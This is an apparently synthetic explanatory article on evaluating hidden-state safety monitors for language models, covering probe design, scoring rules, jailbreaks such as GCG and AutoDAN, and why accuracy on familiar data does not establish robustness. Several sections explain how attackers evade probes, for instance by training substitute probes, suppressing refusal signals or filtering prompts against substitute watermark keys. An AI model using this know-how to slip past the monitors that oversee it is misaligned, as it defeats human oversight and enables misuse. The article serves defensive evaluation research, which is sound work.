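# Testing hidden-state safety monitors: in-distribution accuracy and robustness to GCG and adaptive jailbreaks

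## Hidden-state monitors, jailbreaks and the scores used to judge them

A hidden-state safety monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing text and flags those that resemble the ones produced by harmful requests or answers. Developers use these monitors in addition to training models to refuse, because people keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind already runs them against cyber misuse of its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran one on production traffic as part of a system against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high score on ordinary test data doesn't show how well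 a monitor works against someone trying to get past it, so evaluators have to measure accuracy on ordinary data and robustness to attack separately.

### From prompt to alarm

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, a fixed-length list of numbers that encodes the token and what came before it. This vector is called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers each, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,000 hidden states.

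A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies every number in the hidden state h by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant and s is the score. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The monitor raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold. Since σ(s) always rises with s, a threshold of 0.5 on the sigmoid is the same as a threshold of 0 on the raw score.

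To train the probe, developers collect texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", run them through the language model, and store the hidden states. They then adjust w and b to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. The language model itself does not change. In effect, training searches for a direction in the space of hidden states that separates the two groups, and it can succeed only if the model's own computation has already separated them.

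The direction may represent something that was correlated with harm in the training texts rather than harm itself. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations with serious real-world consequences. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not after they deleted the word "emergency".

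Developers also have to choose which layers to use. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model, and McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of Llama's 80 by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the hidden states of all layers into one vector. On their jailbreak data, probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

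### Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear probe yields one score per token, but the decision to raise an alarm concerns the whole prompt or answer, so the monitor needs a rule for combining them. The plainest rule is the mean of all the scores. A second is the exponential moving average, which updates a running value at each token j,

E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1), starting from E_0 = 0,

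and takes the highest value it reaches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half. McKenzie and colleagues introduced a rule that averages the scores in every run of, say, 40 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

The choice matters most when the harmful part is short and the prompt is long. For example, a 1,000-token prompt might contain 990 harmless tokens that score −2 each and a harmful passage in the middle whose ten tokens score +4 each. The threshold is 0.

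- Mean: (990 × −2 + 10 × 4) / 1,000 = −1.94, no alarm.
- Moving average with α = 0.5: 3.99 at the end of the passage, alarm.
- Maximum over windows of ten tokens: 4.00, alarm.

Kramár and colleagues measured the same effect in prompts close to the maximum length that Gemini accepts, placing harmful cyber requests before, after or among whole code repositories. A linear probe that used the mean missed 99.13% of these requests, while a probe trained the same way but using the moving average missed 1.73%.

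That gain came with more false alarms. In the example above, a single harmless token that scores +4 lifts the moving average from −2 to 1, past the threshold, and a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens gives this many chances to happen. The moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, against 0.5% for the mean, and it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Averaging over a window is less sensitive to a single token. If one token in a ten-token window scores +4 and the other nine score −2, the average is −1.4. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, which takes the maximum over ten-token windows, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. However, unlike the linear probes, it also passes each hidden state through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each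 token, so its results can't be attributed to the window alone.

Probes that learn such token weights are called attention probes. In the basic version, one learned vector produces each token's score and another produces its weight. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results on development data with an attention probe. The plain mean came close, but a probe on the last token alone consistently did badly. Their conversations were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and whether one was high-stakes often depended on the whole conversation. On the very long prompts at Google DeepMind, an ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced that to 1.34% but took 22 times as much compute. The best rule for combining token scores therefore depends on the traffic, and results on short prompts are a poor guide to performance on long ones.

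Monitoring an answer while the model is still writing it is also difficult because a harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, yet the training data of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues have only one label per exchange. If every token counted equally in training, the probe's score would drift towards 0.5 on any opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share. They therefore weight each token's penalty by the exponential of its score, which gives almost no weight to tokens the probe already rates as harmless and a large weight to confident false alarms. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, then use a moving average in operation because it requires storing only one number. Of the versions they compared, the one with both changes let the fewest attacks through.

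### What the monitor costs

The obvious alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation, works but is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost, and Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost.

A probe avoids most of this because the protected model has already computed the hidden states while answering. The probe only adds a weighted sum, which takes one multiplication and one addition per number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate the total for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They assume 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand, arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per token. Running a separate small model, the 4-billion-parameter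 Gemma 3, takes about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues instead list Gemma 3 27B with 62 layers and hidden states of 5,376 numbers. With those figures, the probe needs about 667 thousand operations and the ratio falls to about 12,000, which makes no practical difference.

A probe needs so little compute that a developer can check every token of every conversation and keep the more compute-intensive classifier for doubtful cases. In Anthropic's trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Anthropic's own summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% more compute. A probe can also score an answer while the model generates it, so users don't have to wait for a separate check.

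Only those who run the model and can access its hidden states can get this saving. The operation count also does not measure security. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might withstand direct attacks less well than separate classifiers, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is manipulating, but they did not test this.

### Jailbreaks, static and adaptive

A jailbreak is an input intended to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly defines it, in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, as a direct prompting attack that aims to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance by setting up a role-play. Optimisation programs find others by trying inputs and keeping those that bring the model closer to complying.

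The standard example of such a program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens placed after the harmful request, that makes the model respond affirmatively instead of refusing. The search needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and to its gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the output. Some of the suffixes also work on other models, including ones whose weights are secret.

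GCG in this original form optimises suffixes without considering any monitor, which makes them a static attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the monitor under test. The same search method can produce either kind, depending on whether the monitor is part of what it optimises. An attacker who knows a monitor is present can also adapt without white-box access, by sending prompts and changing them according to what the monitor blocks.

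A test that uses prompts written by human attackers can still be static, though it is easily mistaken for an adaptive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their probes on about 2,500 prompts from external red-teamers, people whom a developer authorises to try to break a safeguard. The test was static because the red-teamers had been attacking a different system and neither knew of the probes nor had access to them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note this caveat when reporting their results.

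### Counting alarms and successful attacks

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends a monitored model 200 harmful requests, each using a jailbreak, and 1,000 harmless requests. The evaluator lets the model answer every request and records whether the monitor raised an alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmful answer | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Harmful request, no harmful answer | 128 | 12 | 140 |
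| Harmless request | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that raise an alarm, here (52 + 128) / 200, or 90%. The other 10% are misses, the share given by the missed-attack percentages above. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, here 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms for innocent users, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

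AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. Computing it exactly requires the scores, but bounds can be calculated from the counts in the table. There are 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. In 180 × 990 = 178,200 of them, only the harmful input raised an alarm, so it must have the higher score. In 20 × 10 = 200, only the harmless input did, so the order is wrong. The other pairs could be ordered either way, so the AUROC is between 0.891 and 0.999. A monitor with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the low false-positive rates that matter in use. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but the best of them caught only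 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so it depends on what counts as success. If an attack succeeds whenever the model gives a harmful answer, the rate in the table is 60 / 200, or 30%. If it succeeds whenever the monitor raises no alarm, the rate is 20 / 200, or 10%. Requiring both gives the joint success rate, which is 8 / 200, or 4%.

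Published papers use all three conventions. Kramár and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of jailbreak prompts that a classifier misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a language model, grading the answer against a list of criteria, finds harmful detail in it and the classifier never raises an alarm while the answer is being written. By this measure, their best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on about 7,000 static red-team exchanges.

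Researchers must also choose how to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows the original GCG work and counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule can count nonsense as a successful attack, and it counts working instructions as a failed attack if they mention that the activity is illegal.

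## Why high accuracy on familiar data does not settle robustness

The detection rate, the false-positive rate and AUROC are all averages over the prompts an evaluator sent. An in-distribution test uses unseen examples from the same sources as the training data, so it estimates how often a monitor will be right on more prompts of that kind. Attackers instead look for one prompt that works, however rare such prompts are in the test data.

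### The average case and the worst case

Let m(x) be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm on prompt x and 0 if it does not. The detection rate on a collection D of harmful prompts is the average

detection rate = E[m(x)], with x drawn at random from D.

Now let A(x) be the set of prompts that an attacker could send in place of x to seek the same harmful help, including x itself. An attacker who can search the whole set will send a prompt that raises no alarm, if the set contains one. The detection rate against this attacker is

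robust detection rate = E[min m(x′)], where the minimum runs over all x′ in A(x).

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, define the same two quantities for classifiers in general. The first is the average loss on unmodified inputs, and the second is the average of the worst loss that any allowed change to each input can cause. They note that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain. Research on image classifiers usually allows any change that alters no pixel's value by more than a small amount. For a language model, choosing the set means deciding what attackers can do.

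The minimum over A(x) can't be larger than m(x), because x is in the set, so the robust detection rate is never higher than the ordinary one. A monitor that catches 70% of plain harmful requests will catch at most 70% under attack, so a low score on familiar data is enough to reject it. A high score does not guarantee robustness. Suppose a harmful request has a million possible wordings and the monitor catches all but one, or 99.9999% of them. A test on 1,000 random wordings has about one chance in a thousand of including the miss, but an attacker who finds that wording gets past the monitor every time.

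Even 100% accuracy on familiar data would not establish robustness. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier for telling positive numbers from negative ones that gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number picked at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's average accuracy is 100%. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so a tiny change can always cause a mistake.

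In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network mislabel it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One of their networks read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. They called the altered images adversarial examples and suggested that these lie in low-probability "pockets" that are rarely found by random sampling around an image.

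### A toy probe

An invented example shows how far the two averages can diverge. A linear probe gives harmful prompts an average score of +3 and harmless prompts an average of −3. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0. It misses a harmful prompt only if the score is more than three standard deviations below the harmful average, which happens 0.13% of the time. False alarms are equally rare, so accuracy is 99.87%, and the AUROC is 0.99999.

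An attacker then finds a way of rewriting harmful prompts that lowers each score by 4. The mean drops from +3 to −1, and the probe now flags only prompts that score more than one standard deviation above the new mean, which is 15.9% of the attacker's prompts. It still scores 99.87% on the original test, because the weights, threshold and test prompts have not changed.

| Reduction in score | Detection rate |
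|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% |
| 1 | 97.72% |
| 2 | 84.13% |
| 3 | 50.00% |
| 4 | 15.87% |
| 5 | 2.28% |

The in-distribution test measures the top row. It gives no information about how far an attacker can push the score, and that determines which of the other rows applies.

Mixing a few attacks into the test set would do little to expose the weakness. If 10 of 10,000 harmful test prompts used the rewriting, the overall detection rate would fall only from 99.87% to 99.78%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the rewritten prompts but also cause more false alarms. A threshold of −1 would catch half of the rewritten prompts and raise false alarms from 0.13% to 2.28% of harmless prompts. A threshold of −2 would catch 84% but flag 15.9% of harmless prompts.

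### Why many dimensions help the attacker

A reduction of 4 looks large beside a standard deviation of 1. In a hidden state with thousands of entries, however, it can come from changes that are individually tiny. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the probe weights them all equally, and the weight vector has length 1. Each weight is then 1/√4096, or 1/64. Lowering every entry by 0.0625 changes the score by

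4,096 × (1/64) × 0.0625 = 4.

If the entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the score the standard deviation assumed above, each entry has moved by only a sixteenth of a standard deviation. With 16 entries instead of 4,096, the attacker would have to move each one by a full standard deviation for the same change in score. In general, changing each of n equally weighted entries by ε moves the score by ε√n.

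This advantage concerns the size of the change per entry. The straight-line length of the change is 4 whatever the number of dimensions. But a typical hidden state in the example has a length of about 64, so a shift of about 6% of that length is enough to hide most harmful prompts.

The same arithmetic explains the probe's accuracy. For the mean scores to be +3 and −3, each entry needs a mean of only about +0.047 for harmful prompts and −0.047 for harmless ones. A classifier using a single entry would be correct 51.9% of the time. The probe reaches 99.87% by combining the weak evidence from all 4,096 entries, and the attacker moves the score in the opposite direction by making a small change to each one.

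The effect depends on the direction of the changes. If each entry moves up or down by 0.0625 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by 0.0625, a sixty-fourth of the shift the attacker achieves. An evaluator who tested the probe with random noise of that size would see a negligible loss of accuracy.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples exist because many small input changes add up. In one test, logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that favored the wrong label raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much. In another test, a neural network with no special training got 89.4% of adversarial images wrong. Training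 on images with random noise left that figure at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, whereas training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether this explains the weakness of deep networks. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several rival explanations, including that the networks are too nonlinear and that they were trained on too few examples. The dispute matters less for a linear probe, because its score is by definition a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state.

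Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with higher ordinary accuracy can be less robust. They constructed a task with many weak features, like the entries in the toy probe, and one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time. The attacker may move each feature by twice the weak features' mean, which is too little to flip the strong one. A classifier that averages the weak features gets more than 99% right on ordinary data and less than 1% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both cases. An evaluator who compared them only on familiar data would choose the first. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that in this task any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% under attack, however much training data it had. The proof covers only their constructed data, and real hidden states may contain features that are both accurate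 and hard to move.

### What a user can reach by typing

The toy attacker changes the entries of the hidden state directly. A chatbot user can only choose tokens, from which the model computes the hidden state, and there may be no tokens that lower all 4,096 entries by 0.0625. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) found attacks on hidden states to be much stronger than attacks on tokens.

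*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states to change how it responds. Under fairly mild assumptions, the paper proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the hidden state that steering does. The model accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of points in a continuous space, and a point shifted by a steering vector has essentially no chance of landing on one of them. Even if someone picks the vector so that the shifted point does land on one, the states almost surely differ again at the next token. The paper also reports a search for matching prompts on three open models, which found none that came close. It concludes that successfully steering a model is not evidence that a prompt could do the same.

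That is a good reason not to infer a detection rate from the toy example, but a much weaker reason to trust a monitor, because an attacker can get past a threshold without an exact match. A linear probe's threshold divides the space of hidden states in two, and any state on the low side gets past it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens also gives the attacker 10^100 different 20-token suffixes to try. Evaluators have to search over actual prompts to find out whether any of these suffixes lowers the score far enough while leaving the request usable.

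### The attacker's two aims

So far the attacker has only had to lower the monitor's score. A real attacker also wants an answer, which the model computes from the same hidden states that the monitor reads. The model therefore has to interpret the harmful request and act on it while its hidden states look harmless to the monitor. This requirement is the best argument for expecting hidden-state monitors to be robust. For example, an unusual encoding can hide a request from a separate text filter, but it helps the attacker only if the model can decode it, and once the model does, the meaning may show up in the hidden states.

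*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) describes when an attack could not both produce a harmful answer and evade the monitor. If hidden states could produce harmful answers only by aligning with a single "harmfulness direction", a linear probe on that direction would catch every successful attack. If many regions of the hidden-state space can lead to harmful answers, a monitor may cover some of them and miss others.

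There is evidence that signs of harm remain inside a model during known jailbreaks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) collected 378 pairs of prompts for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B in which the model refused a plain harmful request but complied with a jailbroken version. It then measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, contributed to the model's internal refusal signal. The jailbreaks weakened some heads, mostly in the earliest layers, but strengthened the response of certain heads in the middle layers. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of plain harmful requests. The jailbreaks seem to have stopped the detection of harm from triggering refusal, without erasing that detection.

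However, the average strength of the signal in the middle layers was 44% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 28% lower in Llama-3. These jailbreaks were also designed only to stop the model from refusing. No monitor was reading the signal, so there was no reason to remove it, and its survival is weak evidence about what would happen if an attack were designed to do so.

The aims conflict more strongly when the probe has learned a direction close to one the model needs for the harmful answer. Extending the toy example, let u be a unit vector along the needed direction, and let θ be the angle between u and the probe's weight vector. An attacker who must leave the component along u unchanged can use only the part of the weight vector perpendicular to u, which has length sin θ. Lowering the score by 4 then takes a change of length 4/sin θ, which is 4 at 90 degrees, as before,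 8 at 30 degrees, and about 23 at 10 degrees. At 0 degrees, no such change can lower the score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a general version for linear classifiers, in which adversarial examples exist even for inputs far from the classifier's boundary when its direction is at a large angle to the true one.

Training does not specifically make the angle small, and a probe may learn something that merely accompanies harm, like the word "emergency" in the example from McKenzie and colleagues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in probes that had over 98% in-distribution accuracy but did far worse on harmful prompts from other sources. The probes still flagged most test prompts after the harmful content was replaced with something innocent and the grammar was kept, as when a question about making a bomb became one about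 making bread. An attacker can rephrase a request without changing its content.

Refusal is a less obvious correlate of harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at two positions in three open models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles.

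To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

If a probe has learned to detect refusal, an attacker who gets the model to comply by suppressing the refusal signal also evades the monitor. A probe on the harmfulness direction has a better chance of catching these attacks, since Zhao and colleagues found that GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates often suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. But persuasive prompts sometimes turned the harmfulness signal negative as well, and the model still answered.

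Robustness can also depend on which tokens' hidden states the monitor reads. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) considers attacks that supply the beginning of the model's answer. At the end of such a prompt, the hidden state resembles that of harmless compliance, even though the harmful request appears earlier in the text. The paper therefore proposes reading the hidden states of the first few generated tokens, when the model is already committed to an answer.

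Direct tests suggest that evading probes interferes with the model's task in some cases but not others. Bailey and colleagues could often get harmful answers past probes, but when the model wrote database queries, avoiding detection made its code wrong more often.

### Same accuracy, different robustness

If a model refuses every harmful prompt in a test set and answers every harmless one, harmfulness and refusal coincide on every example. A probe that has learned to detect harmfulness and one that has learned to detect refusal can then both score 99.9%, and testing on more prompts of the same kind would not reveal which is which. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal in place evades the refusal probe but not the harmfulness probe.

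High accuracy isn't a sign of fragility either. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved for a synthetic dataset that a classifier's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. A lower error rate therefore leaves room for more robustness on that dataset, but the bound depends on the dataset's geometry and can't simply be applied to prompts. For language models, *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes on hidden states were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and held up better under attack at every level of access tested. High accuracy on familiar data is compatible with both that result and the collapse of the toy probe, so it doesn't establish whether a monitor is robust.

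## Choose the attacker the monitor must withstand

The robust detection rate is a minimum over everything an attacker could send, so evaluators can't estimate it until they have decided who the attacker is. They should write that decision down before testing, as a claim that a test could refute. "The monitor is robust to jailbreaks" is too vague, because a critic can refute it by imagining an attacker with unlimited time and a stolen copy of the system, while the developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, a claim that a defence is robust to adversarial examples is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

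### Writing the claim

For an invented monitor, a testable claim might read:

> With the monitor at its current threshold, version 2.1 of the model gives an attacker usable ransomware help on at most 2 of 50 test requests. The attacker knows how the monitor works but not its weights, can send prompts and see which ones the service blocks, and has at most 40 hours and 1,000 prompts. Help is usable if it meets 7 of the 10 criteria on a fixed list, and it counts only if the monitor raises no alarm.

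This specifies the harm, the model, what the attacker knows and can query, the effort allowed, and what counts as success. The version number matters more for a hidden-state monitor than for a separate text filter, because further training changes the hidden states the monitor uses. The last sentence sets the joint success rate as the measure, so an attack fails if the model refuses or the monitor flags the answer.

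An attack that takes 5,000 prompts doesn't refute this claim, but it may show that the claim is too narrow to be useful if real attackers can send that many. The developer should therefore base the limits on a description of the attackers it is worried about. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what a safeguard must prevent, ideally including the threat actors and assumptions, before gathering evidence. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) choose a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They evaluate the safeguards using red-teamers who are on average more competent than the novice and have at least the same resources.

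### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker is unaware of the monitor and tries only to make the model comply. The original form of GCG is this kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that gives no evidence of resistance to further attacks.

An attacker who knows the method but has no access to the deployed monitor can build a substitute and test prompts on it. An attacker who can query the deployed monitor learns how it responds to each prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who see numerical scores from those who see only the final output, because a score shows whether a failed prompt came close. White-box attackers have the weights and gradients of both the model and the monitor.

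For a closed model behind an API, evaluators should expect attackers to know the method, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published descriptions of their probes. If the service blocks flagged answers, attackers can test prompts against the monitor, though they may not be able to tell a block from an ordinary refusal. If it only logs alarms for later review, they learn nothing at the time. White-box access would require a leak, a theft or an insider. Attackers without it can still practise on open models, and *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreak robustness, includes such surrogate models in its definition of a black-box attacker.

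If a model's weights are published, anyone who runs it themselves can leave the monitor out, so a claim about the monitor makes sense only for a service that hosts the model. People attacking that service can use the published weights to compute the model's hidden states and gradients, even if the host keeps its probe secret. They can also train their own probe on public data. If the host publishes its probe as well, white-box access is the realistic assumption.

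It makes sense to test a monitor against a stronger attacker than the developer expects, partly because the monitor's design tends to become known. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a secret key is public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says any compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the red team extra advantages because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can.

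Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to weaker ones, but not vice versa. In practice, though, evaluators observe only that a particular white-box attack failed. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the defence, and a search that needs only queries may then succeed. A white-box test therefore doesn't replace tests with weaker attackers.

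A monitor can fail against a white-box attacker and still stop nearly everyone who will ever attack it. This is a reason to report results separately for each level of attacker knowledge, and to justify any secret that the weaker levels rely on. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

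### A monitor with a secret key

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden-state monitor designed around such a secret. The paper first appeared in March, and the figures here come from its July revision.

Activation watermarking trains the model to use a randomly chosen direction in its hidden states, whereas an ordinary probe relies on a direction that already exists there. The secret key k is the seed of a random number generator, which produces the direction as a vector w with as many entries as the hidden state. The developers fine-tune the model so that its hidden states point towards w while it writes a harmful answer and away from w while it writes a harmless one. A second term in the training objective penalises changes in the model's next-token predictions, to keep its answers close to those of the original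 model.

For the hidden state h of each token in an answer, the monitor computes the cosine similarity

c = (h·w) / (|h| |w|),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It averages these values over the answer, giving later tokens more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. The threshold comes from harmless answers set aside for the purpose, 1% of which may raise an alarm.

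Someone who knows all of this except k can generate a different key and train a substitute. But two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about ±1/64, so an attacker who learns to avoid one key's direction learns little about how to avoid another's.

The claim assumes an attacker who knows the original model, the algorithm and how the defender draws keys. The attacker has unlimited compute and can send unlimited prompts to the deployed model, but can't query the deployed monitor and gets no feedback from it. Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive to a family of monitors if the attacker queries a member of the family and uses its score or decision to generate or select prompts for the attack. A substitute with a different key belongs to the family, so testing prompts on one makes an attack adaptive,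 but rewording a prompt after the model refuses does not. This definition is narrower than the usual one, since an attack would count as non-adaptive if a person read about the monitor and wrote a prompt by hand without trying it on any monitor in the family.

Aremu and colleagues tested the monitor on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used AutoDAN, a program that searches for text to put in front of a harmful request. An adaptive version also favors prompts that evade a substitute monitor. The table gives the share of harmful answers that raised no alarm, with every monitor set to a 1% false-positive rate.

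| Monitor | Non-adaptive AutoDAN | Adaptive AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The attacker of the ordinary probe never saw it and trained another one instead, yet the deployed probe's miss rate rose from 75% to 93%. Aremu and colleagues attribute this to retrained probes finding the same direction. Keeping a probe's weights secret therefore offers little protection, because retraining would not give the developer a substantially different probe. An attacker who knows the method may do almost as well against such a monitor as one who has the weights.

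The 37% for activation watermarking is an average over pairs of keys, with individual pairs ranging from 24% to 59%. When the attacker's key matched the real one, every selected prompt evaded the monitor, because Aremu and colleagues had selected only prompts that evaded that key.

But the watermark missed more answers under the non-adaptive attack than under the adaptive one. An attacker who knows the method can still use the non-adaptive attack, so its 68% miss rate is the better guide to the risk from AutoDAN. That is still the lowest worst-case miss rate of the four monitors, though by a smaller margin than in the adaptive column. The secrecy of the key explains why optimising against the wrong key didn't help, but not why misses fell. The two sets of prompts may differ in other ways.

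Aremu and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that kept only prompts that evaded four substitutes with different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 passed, and 6 of those evaded a fifth key that stood in for the real one. They report this as a 0.6% success rate, counting all 1,000 candidates. However, the attacker filters the prompts privately and sends only the 16 survivors, so 37.5% of the prompts that reach the provider succeed. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%.

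The key may not meet both conditions for a secret. Replacing it means fine-tuning the model again, which took about 4 GPU-hours here but would take far more for a large commercial model. The fine-tuning also lowered scores on seven tests of ordinary ability by up to 2.2 percentage points. Whether an attacker could extract the key is unknown, because the threat model rules out any feedback from the monitor. A provider that blocks answers or bans accounts after an alarm gives some feedback, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor. The threat model also allows unlimited compute, but the adaptive search used about 14 GPU-hours on a single graphics card, so the experiments support a claim about an attacker with roughly that budget.

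### Repeated attempts

A rate per attempt says little about an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 2% and N = 100, this probability is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. It first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt.

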